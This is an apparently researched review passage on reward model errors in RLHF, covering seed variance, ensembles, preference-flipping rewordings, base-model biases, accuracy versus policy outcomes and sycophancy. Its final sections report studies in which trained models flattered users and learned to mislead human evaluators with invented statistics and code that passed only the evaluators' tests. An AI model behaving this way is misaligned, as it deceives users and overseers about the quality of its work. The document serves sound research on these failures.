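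The two studies also reached different results for plain averaging, which did as well as any other method in the tests by Eisenstein and colleagues. The difference may be due to how strongly each study selected. Eisenstein and colleagues chose from up to 64 answers, a KL divergence of at most 3.2, while Coste and colleagues used much smaller models and chose from up to 12,500, a KL divergence of 8.4. One badly wrong ensemble member is more likely to determine which answer is chosen from 12,500 than from 64. Eisenstein and colleagues did find that the pessimistic methods were slightly better on summaries with the smallest T5 models.

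Both experiments used small models by current standards. In both, ensembles rarely did worse than a single reward model, and they helped most where the members' errors differed. Coste and colleagues' more favourable conclusion holds for errors that vary between fine-tuning runs, which probably dominated in their setting.

### Averaging weights instead of scores

Running five reward models takes five times as much compute as running one. A less demanding method is to average the models' weights and run the single resulting network. In the two-input example, this gives exactly the same result as averaging the scores, because the score is a weighted sum. In a neural network, it only approximates averaging the scores, and the approximation works when the networks are closely related. *Rewarded soups* (2023), which applies the method to policies, attributes lower variance and more stable performance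 to weight averaging.

According to Eisenstein and colleagues, research on weight-averaged reward models has only averaged models that share a pretraining run. Two networks from different runs can store the same knowledge in different places, so the average of their weights may be useless. Weight averaging can therefore replace a fine-tuning ensemble with less compute, but it can't replace a pretraining ensemble.

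### Seed variance on a current benchmark

More recent reward models also depend on the seed. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, a project mainly about choosing which answers to label. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model into a reward model with five different seeds and tested it on RewardBench 2, a public test with six categories. They then trained it five more times with the seed fixed at 42, because a calculation split across several processors can be rounded differently from one run to the next.

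The overall score had a standard deviation of 1.1 points across seeds and 0.4 points across reruns of the same seed. For Ties, a category that tests how a reward model handles answers of similar quality, the figures were 7.2 and 0.8 points. Most of the variation therefore came from the seed rather than the hardware. These standard deviations are rough estimates because each is based on five runs.

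Reward models trained with different seeds can have similar overall scores but differ greatly in individual categories. Seed 42 improved the overall score by 29.2 points over the base model, close to the five-seed average of 29.8. But it gained 54.6 points on safety, compared with an average of 45.3, and 44.4 points in the Focus category, compared with an average of 49.5.

Melikidze and colleagues treat differences of at least 2 points on RewardBench 2 as significant, which is a rather low threshold for comparing single runs. If each score has a standard deviation of 1.1 points, the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of about 1.6 points, so two runs of the same procedure would differ by more than 2 points about one time in five. Many published improvements in reward modelling are this size.

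All these runs started from the same pretrained model. The T5 results suggest that repeating the pretraining would add more variation, but few groups could afford to test this at 8 billion parameters.

### When rewording reverses a preference

A single reward model can also reverse its preference between two answers when one is reworded without changing its meaning. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) describes a program that searches for such rewordings. It finds the words that most influence the score, has GPT-4o replace them, and repeats this until the preference flips. The search succeeded against several recent reward models, including two that rank near the top of public tests.

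In one example, a user says they feel better when drunk. The reward model first scored an answer suggesting breathing exercises higher than one expressing pleasure that the user enjoyed drinking. After both answers were reworded, it scored the second higher. The rewording may not have been neutral, though. The better answer now began with "Wow", and the worse one included a question about how the user felt on days when they chose not to drink, so some readers might have changed their preference too.

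A cruder method adds a stock sentence to each answer. A reward model correctly scored 2 August 1776 above 4 July as the date the Declaration of Independence was signed. It scored the July answer higher after the August answer was given a warning that it might be harmful or misleading and the July answer an assurance that it was helpful and safe.

The paper reports 0% accuracy on the altered pairs because the researchers used only pairs that the model had first ranked correctly and kept only alterations that reversed the ranking. The figure therefore doesn't measure how often ordinary rewording would reverse a preference. The existence of such alterations still matters, because policy training also searches for wordings that score well.

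The researchers found it easier to correct for added stock sentences than for rewording. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features, and learned a correction to the score from those features. On Anthropic's data, the correction restored the right order for 81% to 100% of the pairs with added sentences, depending on the reward model, but for 21% to 65% of the reworded pairs.

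The weights stay the same in these reversals, so random seeds don't cause them. The cause is probably similar, though, because the labels don't prevent the model from relying on wording unrelated to quality. The reward models in the experiment differ in base model and training data, so the results can't show whether the same rewordings would cause reversals in a model retrained with another seed.

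### The choice of base model

Some differences between reward models that look random come from the language model the developer started with. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten leading open reward models to score every word and word fragment in the models' vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A model based on Google's Gemma scored variations of "love" highest. Another model from the same developer, trained on the same preference data but based on Meta's Llama, scored variations of "freedom" highest.

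A follow-up, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), reports that the base model accounts for just over a quarter of the variance in how much the ten models' word rankings differ. The rest could come from preference data, training methods or seeds.

The follow-up used 54 versions of the question and lists of words that psychologists had sorted into "agency" words, which concern individual goals (such as success and skills), and "communion" words, which concern relationships (such as love and friends). Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing ever, as it should if the scores reflect something like values and not just a tendency to score certain words highly.

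The same split appears in the probabilities that Llama and Gemma assign to these words before any reward modelling. To compare them directly, Christian and colleagues used DPO's implicit reward, the logarithm of the ratio between two models' probabilities. They weighted it by how likely the models were to use each word, so that words neither model would write didn't dominate. In all 21 pairings of a Llama model with a Gemma model, the implicit reward for turning Gemma into Llama was higher for "freedom" than for "love".

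They then trained their own reward models from small Llama and Gemma models, using the same preference data and settings for both. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the Llama and Gemma reward models was widest at the start, narrowed over roughly the first third of training, and then held steady. In runs on another dataset, about 100,000 comparisons removed most of the gap. But reward models based on Qwen, a Chinese model family, still differed from both the Llama and Gemma ones after 100,000 comparisons. A large gap also remained between two public reward models trained on more than 630,000 comparisons, though their training method is designed to preserve some of the base model's abilities and may also preserve its leanings.

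A single pair of runs can't separate the base model's influence from chance, since another seed might have given a different gap. But the gap has the same direction in reward models from several developers, with two sources of preference data and at many sizes. This is evidence for a lasting influence, because differences between seeds should have no consistent direction. The 21 pairings are weaker evidence than 21 independent tests would be, because models in a family share much of their training. Training with several seeds for each base model would show how much of the gap in any one experiment is due to chance.

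Averaging over fine-tuning seeds can't remove a leaning that all the runs inherit from one base model. An ensemble with members from different model families might offset some of it, but only where the families lean in different directions. Christian and colleagues found that Qwen-based reward models lean towards communion even more strongly than Gemma-based ones, so adding Qwen-based models to a Gemma-based ensemble would strengthen that leaning. These experiments also don't show which family is closer to the gold reward, because people disagree about whether love or freedom is the greatest thing ever.

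## Experiments that trace reward errors into the trained policy

The reward model that ranks the most test pairs correctly may not produce the best policy, because training exposes the policy to some of the reward model's errors far more than to others. Developers usually use this ranking accuracy to choose among reward models built from different base models or with different seeds.

### Ranking accuracy

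Ranking accuracy is the share of answer pairs in which the reward model gives the higher score to the answer with the higher gold reward. In practice, researchers use preference labels or a gold reward model to decide which answer that is. The table shows four possible answers to the nervous speaker and the scores that two hypothetical reward models give them.

| Answer | Gold reward | Model 1 | Model 2 |
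|---|---|---|---|
| A short plan with some sympathy | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Blunt advice | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| A page of reassurance | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| An off-topic reply | 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

Both models rank four of the six pairs correctly, so both have an accuracy of 67%. Model 1 wrongly ranks the blunt advice last, but it still ranks the best of the four answers first. Model 2 ranks the page of reassurance first, which has a gold reward of only 0.2.

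Some tests are stricter and require the preferred answer to outscore several rejected ones at once. On this prompt, model 1 would pass such a test and model 2 would fail. The stricter tests are a better guide to best-of-n, which uses only the top answer, but they ignore how the model orders the rest.

### How well accuracy predicts lost reward

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, reversing a different share of the labels for each. They treated each model in turn as the gold reward model and the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 combinations. For each one they optimised a policy against the proxy, using either best-of-n or PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with no KL penalty. They then calculated

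$$\frac{\text{gain in gold reward from optimising the proxy}}{\text{gain in gold reward from optimising the gold model itself}}$$

A ratio of 1 means that using the proxy cost nothing. The shortfall is an estimate of what they call policy regret.

More accurate proxies trained better policies on average. The correlation between accuracy and this ratio was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.64 for PPO, so a linear fit on accuracy would explain about 57% and 41% of the variation. Proxies with similar accuracy still gave quite different results. These correlations probably overstate how well accuracy predicts policy quality in practice, because the ten models ranged from good to deliberately spoiled. A developer choosing among several good models would be comparing much smaller differences in accuracy.

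How well accuracy predicted regret also depended on the choice of test pairs. For best-of-n, the prediction was strongest when the preferred answers were of middling quality and the rejected ones were poor. For PPO, which moves the policy further, it was strongest when the preferred answers were among the best and the rejected ones were middling. Taking the test answers from the policy itself didn't consistently help. Rewording the test prompts weakened the prediction for PPO but had less effect for best-of-n.

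Using more answers per prompt made accuracy a somewhat better predictor. With five answers instead of two, the rank correlation rose from 0.635 to 0.656 for best-of-n and from 0.642 to 0.671 for PPO. Five answers form ten pairs, so 1,000 answers yield 2,000 comparisons in groups of five but only 500 in groups of two. The gains were smaller than the reported spread of the two-answer results, about 0.04. With five answers the spread fell below 0.02, so the main benefit may be a steadier estimate.

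However, people have to rank those extra answers. When Wen and colleagues fixed the number of noisy comparisons annotators could make, more answers per prompt still helped best-of-n, though the benefit soon faded when that number was small. More answers did not significantly help PPO.

They also asked whether accuracy can predict overoptimisation. If the gold reward and the error are independent and normally distributed, accuracy $a$ determines what share $s$ of a gain in proxy reward is also a gain in gold reward. Wen and colleagues worked this out numerically, but there is a simple formula:

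$$s = \sin^2\!\big(180^\circ \times (a - \tfrac12)\big)$$

An accuracy of 67% gives a share of 25%, 75% gives 50%, and 90% gives 90%. The best-of-n results included clear exceptions to this curve. When the gold model was trained on unreversed labels, gold reward hardly fell as n grew. When it was trained with 15% of the labels reversed, gold reward fell with nearly all the proxies, including some about as accurate as those in the first case. Independent normal errors never make gold reward fall, so these proxies must also have had errors of another kind, and the two kinds can't be told apart by accuracy.

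### Correct rankings with gaps that are too small

A policy can also learn slowly from a reward model that ranks answers correctly. The usual training methods, called policy gradient methods, sample several answers from the policy and make those that score above average more probable. If the reward model gives all the likely answers nearly the same score, even in the right order, the gradient is small and each update changes the policy only slightly.

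*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures this with the variance of the proxy reward across the policy's own answers to a prompt. Suppose the policy writes the short plan half the time and the blunt advice the other half. A reward model that scores them 0.51 and 0.50 has a variance of 0.000025, while one that scores them 0.8 and 0.2 has a variance of 0.09, even though both rank the pair correctly. Multiplying every score by a constant greater than one would also raise the variance, so Razin and colleagues put all reward models on a common scale before comparing them. Low variance then means that a model gives the policy's likely answers similar scores relative to its scale.

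They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward, whether gold or proxy, by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the variance to the power of −1/3, so a variance a thousand times smaller raises this minimum time tenfold. For a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for every answer, they also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow, while training with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly can be fast if it scores one good answer far above all the others.

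To test this, they trained Pythia, a 2.8-billion-parameter language model. ArmoRM, a public reward model, served as the gold reward model and labelled the data for five proxies. These proxies differed in how many of their training pairs came from the policy and how many from other language models. A sixth proxy was the gold model with the gaps between its scores reduced, but it still ranked every pair correctly. The table shows two of the five trained proxies, the sixth proxy, and the gold model.

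| Reward model | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on other models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained only on other models' answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold model with reduced gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold model | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate proxy with reduced gaps raised gold reward much more slowly than less accurate proxies. For the first two passes through the prompts, one proxy raised gold reward faster than training directly on the gold model did. Across the six proxies, the gain in gold reward after one pass had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers. The average of variance and overall accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94.

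There were only six proxies, and the negative correlation with accuracy depends on the artificial one. Among the five trained proxies, variance and accuracy on the policy's answers rose together, so those five alone can't show which of the two helped. The comparison with the reduced-gap model isolates variance because that model ranks answers exactly as the gold model does.

The head start didn't last as training continued. Gold reward levelled off sooner when policies were trained on a proxy than when they were trained on the gold model, and it could then fall. Policies trained with accurate reward models also tended to reach a given gold reward at a smaller KL divergence.

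Reward variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model, because policies differ in which answers they are likely to give. When Razin and colleagues trained several policies with four public reward models, the best reward model differed from policy to policy. The least accurate of the four had the highest variance with every policy. It produced the largest rise in proxy reward, but not in gold reward.

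Sometimes even the gold reward is the same for every answer the policy writes to a question. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reports training a 1.7-billion-parameter policy on questions with an answer key, using groups of eight answers. In 57% of the groups, all eight answers were right or all eight were wrong, so even a perfect reward would have given the policy almost no training signal. The proxy stayed accurate on the policy's own answers throughout the 100-step run, slightly underestimating how often they were right. The run may have been too short for the policy to find answers that the proxy overrated.

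### Errors that harm, errors that don't and errors that help

In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, much the same group works out which errors affect training. In the simplest case, training on one answer doesn't directly change the others. Each answer $y$ has a logit $\theta_y$, a number whose exponential is proportional to the answer's probability. Policy gradient training changes it at the rate

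$$\frac{d\theta_y}{dt} = \pi(y)\,\big(\hat r(y) - \bar r\big)$$

where $\bar r$ is the average proxy reward under the current policy. The bracket is called the advantage. The pull on an answer is therefore its probability times its advantage, so a common answer that scores a little above average can gain more than a rare one that scores far above it.

The researchers simulated a policy with five possible answers, one of them excellent, one decent and three poor. The table gives the pulls at the start of training, first with the gold reward and then with a proxy that wrongly scores the decent answer −1.

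| Answer | Probability | Gold reward | Pull with the gold reward | Pull with the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 5% | 1 | 0.05 | 0.095 |
| Decent | 50% | 0.8 | 0.40 | −0.05 |
| Each poor answer | 15% | −1 | −0.15 | −0.015 |

With the gold reward, the decent answer's logit rises eight times as fast as the excellent one's, and the excellent answer's probability falls at first. Training stalls once the policy gives the decent answer nearly every time. The average reward is then close to 0.8, so the decent answer has almost no advantage, and the excellent answer is too rare to contribute much to the gradient. With the mistaken proxy, the policy moves straight towards the excellent answer.

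The paper sorts errors into three categories, which can be illustrated with the nervous speaker:

- A harmful error gives the page of reassurance the highest score, so that long training leads the policy to it. Giving a common but useless answer a middling score is also harmful, because the policy can stall there even if the best answer scores higher.
- A benign error gives an off-topic reply −0.5 instead of −1 when the average is 0. The reply loses probability either way. The paper also counts wrong scores for very improbable answers as benign.
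- A beneficial error gives a common, decent answer such as the blunt advice a low score, so that the policy doesn't settle on it before finding the better plan.

The researchers prove that the decent answer can delay training for arbitrarily long if the excellent answer starts out rare enough, but the guarantee is weaker in relative terms. If the excellent answer has starting probability $p$, training takes at least on the order of $p^{-14/13}$ with the gold reward and at most on the order of $p^{-1}$ with the mistaken proxy. The true ratio between these times may be larger, but the proved ratio grows only as $p^{-1/13}$, so making the excellent answer a million times rarer multiplies it by less than three.

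The theory assumes a single prompt and a linear softmax policy, in which each logit is a weighted sum of fixed features of the answer. It also assumes exact gradients, whereas real training estimates them from a sample of answers. When answers share features, training on one also changes the logits of similar ones. If the decent and excellent answers are similar enough, rewarding the decent one can help the policy reach the excellent one, and the error may no longer be beneficial.

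An experiment with a real language model suggests that the stalling isn't just a product of these assumptions. The researchers trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model to follow two formatting instructions at once, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each instruction the response followed, and the other gave a point only for following both. When one instruction was much easier at the start, the half-point reward could lead the model to learn only that one. With the all-or-nothing reward, the model in that setting learned both instructions in about half of the runs and neither in the rest. When the instructions were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work well.

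### Rare answers with high scores

The claim that errors on improbable answers hardly matter and the earlier example of the page of reassurance are both correct, because they concern different amounts and methods of optimisation. In that example, the starting model wrote the page once in 10,000 answers, yet a reward model that overrated it could ruin the policy.

The proof that such errors are benign covers training only up to a chosen time $T$. Let $Z$ be the set of answers with wrong scores, $\Delta$ the largest error among them and $B$ the length of the longest feature vector. Training on the proxy and training on the gold reward then give policies whose probabilities for any set of answers differ by at most $\varepsilon$, provided that

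$$\pi_0(Z) \;\le\; \frac{2\varepsilon}{\Delta\, e^{10B^2T}}$$

With $\Delta = B = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the wrongly scored answers must start with a combined probability below about 1 in a million for $T = 1$, and below 1 in 24 billion for $T = 2$. This is a worst-case guarantee, so training may stay safe for much longer.

Suppose the proxy scores the page of reassurance 1 point above every other answer. If answers share no features, its initial pull is only about 0.0001. By the equation for the logits, the page then needs about 5,000 to 10,000 units of training time to reach a probability of one half, depending on how the rest is distributed, so a short run would barely change its probability. But if training on similar, more common answers raises its log-odds by a steady 0.5 per unit of time, it reaches one half in about 18 units. Language models routinely share features between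 answers, so a policy that learns to add one reassuring sentence also becomes more likely to write a page of them.

Other methods don't multiply the advantage by the answer's current probability. Best-of-n often returns the page when n is large. The policy that exactly optimises the KL-penalised objective with $\beta = 0.1$ returns it 69% of the time, though a short training run may stop long before reaching that policy. The theory also limits rewards to between −1 and 1. With heavy-tailed errors, a rare answer could have a large enough advantage to make up for its low probability.

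### Counting only the errors that could do harm

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* uses the theory to adjust ranking accuracy. Its harm-aware accuracy does not count a wrong ranking as an error if every rejected answer scores below the policy's average proxy reward, because such answers should lose probability anyway. Estimating that average requires a few sampled answers per prompt (the researchers used ten). A weighted version also gives less weight to pairs the policy is unlikely to write.

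They trained four policies with between 1 and 3 billion parameters, each with 13 public reward models, and used ArmoRM as the gold reward model. In the published results, switching from plain to harm-aware accuracy raises the rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the policy's gain in gold reward from 0.14 to 0.29 for a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy and from −0.11 to about 0.4 for a 1-billion-parameter one. For an OLMo policy, the correlation stays negative, going from −0.21 to −0.18. With only 13 reward models, correlations of this size could easily arise by chance. Weighting by probability didn't consistently help.

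The reward model InternLM2-1.8B, which ranked 82.8% of the training pairs correctly, lowered the smaller Llama policy's gold reward by 1.9, while the other twelve reward models raised it by 0.35 to 0.46. With the OLMo policy, however, InternLM2-1.8B produced the largest gain of all 13. A developer could not have predicted this difference from plain accuracy, which doesn't depend on the policy, or from harm-aware accuracy, which does but was almost identical for the two policies (85.0% and 85.4%).

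### Benchmarks and results after training

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, found that a reward model's benchmark score predicts its results in best-of-n sampling much better than its results in reinforcement learning. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts, and in most categories the reward model must pick the one correct answer from four. Across 113 reward models, the score correlated at 0.87 with best-of-16 results on tests of mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and other skills.

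Malik and colleagues also used 17 reward models to train a policy with PPO. The policy started with an average test score of 54.1. Very poor reward models gave worse results, but those that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark produced policies of similar quality, with scores close to the 60.3 of a comparable model trained with DPO. So above a certain level, a higher benchmark score improved the policy little, even though this range is far wider than the differences that a change of seed usually causes.

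Some of the highest-scoring reward models hardly improved the policy. They were trained from a different starting model than the policy, in some cases just another fine-tuned version of the same Llama base model. Results also dropped when the reward model was trained on different prompts from the policy. Malik and colleagues conclude that high accuracy is necessary but not sufficient, and they advise developers to copy a good reward model's training recipe instead of using the model itself. They report the best checkpoint of each run, so their results don't show how far a policy would have declined with longer training.

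That choice can change which reward model looks better. It would do so for the reasoning judge in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, whose policy peaked and then fell behind. It would matter less for the paper's judges that answer without reasoning first, because special training raised their policy's peak gold rating from 476 to 961 and the advantage lasted for the whole run.

For an earlier benchmark, *Preference Proxy Evaluations* (2024), Frick, Li and colleagues used nine reward models to choose training pairs for DPO and collected 12,190 human votes on the resulting chatbots. Accuracy on human preferences predicted the votes better than the other measures they tried. A reward model's scores in its weakest categories predicted the votes better than its average score did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. Frick and colleagues suggest that a policy can exploit any area where its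 reward model is weak. Unlike PPO, DPO doesn't score new answers during training, so the experiment can't show how well accuracy predicts the results of PPO.

Reward model benchmarks seem to predict a trained policy's results better when they test what the policy will have to do. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) reports results for 17 reward models and a multilingual policy. Accuracy on its cultural benchmark explained more than 60% of the variation in the trained policies' results, compared with less than 10% for accuracy on a general multilingual benchmark. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that its test of individual users' preferences predicts best-of-n and PPO results better than other benchmarks do. Each paper proposed the benchmark that it found most predictive, so independent tests would be more convincing.

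A reward model can also choose the right answer for a bad reason. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user froze during a presentation. The judge, a language model that explains its choice, correctly prefers the sympathetic answer, but only because that answer has a bulleted list. A policy trained with this judge could learn to write lists instead of showing sympathy.

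Lai and colleagues compared two judges whose accuracy differed by less than one percentage point on each of three benchmarks, using each judge separately to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy. The proxy reward rose steadily in both runs, but one policy kept improving while the other's test results collapsed. On one benchmark, the judge used in the run that collapsed gave unsound reasons for 59% of its correct choices, compared with 40% for the other judge.

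Across the judges they tested, accuracy correlated with the trained policy's average test score at 0.22 to 0.38. When they counted a choice as correct only if the reason was also sound, the correlation rose to between 0.92 and 0.96. They tested only a handful of judges and had trained some of them to give sound reasons, so those judges and the collapsed policy could account for much of the difference. They used Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, to write most of the reference reasons and to check whether each judge's reasons matched them. A judge's written reasons may also not be what determined its choice.

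## Evidence from human judges and deployed chatbots

Human judges can notice flaws that a gold reward model misses, but a convincing wrong answer can fool them too.

### People's verdict on heavily optimised summaries

*Learning to summarize from human feedback*, a 2020 paper from OpenAI, tested a reward model against people's judgement. Its researchers trained language models to summarise Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens (words or pieces of words), and labelers compared the results with the posters' own summaries. The labelers preferred the summaries of the largest trained model, with 6.7 billion parameters, about 70% of the time, or about 65% after a correction for length.

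To test how far they could optimise against a reward model, the researchers trained a series of policies against an earlier version of it, each with a different KL coefficient. Labelers again compared each policy's summaries with the human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, people's ratings fell increasingly short of the reward model's predictions, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences. One policy reached a KL divergence of 250. Best-of-n would need about $10^{109}$ summaries per post to reach the same divergence, so no sampling experiment could reproduce this test.

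The researchers suggest that the reward model had too little capacity and was trained on too few comparisons, from too narrow a range of summaries. Chance in training may also have contributed, since the test used a single reward model. The reward model also had a systematic bias against shorter summaries, even when they were better, which people shared to a much lesser degree. When labelers made small edits to improve summaries, the reward model preferred the edited version 82.8% of the time and a separate group of people did so 84.1% of the time. For edits that also made the summary shorter, the figures were 62.6% and 76.4%.

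The same paper shows that a badly chosen signal is enough to cause overoptimisation, even without label noise or a random seed. ROUGE has neither, because it is a fixed formula that counts how many words a summary shares with a human-written one. It agreed with labelers on about 57% of comparisons between summaries from models trained only to imitate human examples, but on about 50%, no better than chance, when the summaries came from a policy trained on human feedback. When the researchers used best-of-n to maximise ROUGE, quality peaked earlier and at a much lower level than with any of the learned reward models.

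### Training on one reward model and measuring with another

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) ran the split-data check that Lambert describes, in which one reward model trains the policy and another evaluates it. They tested models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. In every case the two scores agreed closely at first, but later the evaluating model gave lower scores than the training one. Larger reward models were more robust.

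The KL penalty barely constrained the policies. Its coefficient was 0.001, and the KL divergence usually stayed below 100, so the penalty usually took less than 0.1 points off the reward.

Random label noise, limited data and randomness in training all widen the gap between the two scores, and the test can't separate their effects. It also doesn't detect errors that both models share.

Bai and colleagues also asked crowdworkers to compare snapshots of a policy taken during training. The crowdworkers preferred the later snapshots, but by less than the preference model's scores predicted. The researchers attribute a significant part of the shortfall to the policy's answers being unlike those the preference model was trained on. They then trained two policies on equal amounts of data, about 44,000 comparisons each, and crowdworkers clearly preferred the one whose data included answers from already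 optimised policies. Wolf and colleagues later reached a similar conclusion with a gold reward model.

Crowdworkers' preferences are an imperfect standard. Anthropic told its workers that lying isn't helpful, but they often preferred answers with broken web links, which they could have checked with a single click. The reward models made similar mistakes. In one comparison, the question was how US presidential elections work. One answer admitted not knowing and suggested a web search, while the other gave a fluent explanation with the wrong number of electors. The reward models strongly preferred the fluent answer. Anthropic's researchers had written both answers by hand, so the reward models may have failed as much because the text was unfamiliar as because they had learned the workers' habits.

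Bai and colleagues' early policies recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. The researchers traced this habit to their labeling instructions, which the crowdworkers had followed correctly. For the harmlessness data, workers had tried to provoke the assistant and then picked the *more* harmful of two answers. The conversation continued from that answer, so after the first turn the data contained few examples of a good reply to a harmful request, and a stock evasion was enough to score well. Training on a larger share of ordinary requests for help partly solved the problem.

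### How much people like agreement

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found it in all five assistants they tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. For example, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions when a user asked "Are you sure?"

"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" tested whether human labels encourage sycophancy by having GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data by 23 features, such as how truthful or assertive each answer was. A logistic regression on these features predicted 71.3% of held-out human choices, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's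 beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred.

Optimisation can magnify an effect of that size. If labels split 56 to 44, the optimal policy with a KL coefficient of 0.1 multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by 11. The measured results were more mixed, presumably because the reward model also rewarded truthfulness. When Sharma and colleagues used Claude 2's reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers, the chosen answers were less likely to adopt a user's mistaken belief. But during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the policy became more likely to praise arguments the user liked and to repeat users' mistakes. Some sycophancy preceded reinforcement learning, so the reward model can't have been its only source.

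They also tested people and Claude 2's reward model on 266 common misconceptions. The reward model scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. This comparison favored the agreeing answer, which was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts, while the correction gave no explanation. When the correction explained the mistake, the reward model usually scored it higher, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the agreeing answer higher 45% of the time.

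Crowdworkers also usually preferred the explained correction, though less reliably on harder misconceptions. Because they didn't hold the mistaken beliefs themselves and weren't allowed to look anything up, their mistakes show how hard it is to tell a persuasive argument from a correct one, rather than how much people enjoy being agreed with.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, point out that agreeing with a user is often the right response, since some users are right. They had a language model grade how strongly each answer supported the user's claim and whether the claim deserved support. Besides Anthropic's data, they examined Chatbot Arena, where the public votes on answers from two chatbots, and Community Alignment, whose annotators come from five countries. The last column of the table is calculated from the other columns and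 excludes ties.

| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | More agreeable answer wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (HH-RLHF) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

Much of this preference is harmless in the first two datasets. When the user made a valid factual claim, the more agreeable answer led by about 14 points in both. When the user made an invalid claim about morals or relationships, it led by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in Anthropic's data, but trailed by 2.3 in Community Alignment. Some of these categories may contain little more than 100 comparisons, in which case a result could be off by more than 10 points.

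Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that annotators don't generally prefer flattery, but add that a reward model could still learn to favour it from sensible labels. If most users in the data are right, agreeing with the user and being correct usually go together, so the labels give little evidence of which one annotators preferred. The error would then come from ambiguity in the data, much like the choice between sympathy and length in the example with two random seeds.

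They also found sources of sycophancy that involve no human labels. In one experiment, AI judges scored a small Llama model's answers using rubrics based on values such as empathy and social harmony. After 1,000 training steps, models trained with rubrics that emphasized these values agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than models trained with rubrics that played them down. The researchers had picked these values because they seemed likely to have this effect; among values chosen at random, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it. Putting a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points across 14 finished models, without further training. Sycophancy in a deployed chatbot therefore doesn't prove that its reward was faulty.

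### Wrong answers that became more convincing

A policy could also win more approval by hiding its mistakes better. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on two tasks with known correct answers. (This is not the Wen who studied ranking accuracy.) In one task, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model answered questions about long stories by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. In the other, a model of the same size wrote short programs.

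The question-answering model was trained against two reward models, one built for the task and one based on Chatbot Arena votes. The programming model earned its reward by passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because a pilot study had shown that people check programs with a few simple tests. Then 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer with the story in front of them, and 10 programming students had ten minutes to judge each program.

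Approval rose after training, but correctness barely changed. The last two columns show how often people accepted wrong outputs on the questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before | Wrong outputs accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model built for the task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, reward model from Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
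| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained story model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that passed the evaluators' own tests but failed others. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they weren't simply making less effort. When Wen and colleagues trained on correctness itself, the models became more accurate and misled people much less often.

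A later reanalysis in ICLR Blogposts, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, casts doubt on how far these results apply to ordinary training. Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll inspected the code and found that the training program had cut the stories from an average of about 5,000 tokens to a few hundred. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the shortened stories no longer contained enough information to answer the question, so the policy had little chance of being right. The reward models were never given the stories, so they could only judge whether an argument sounded good. In a rerun of the original set-up, the trained policy gave the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

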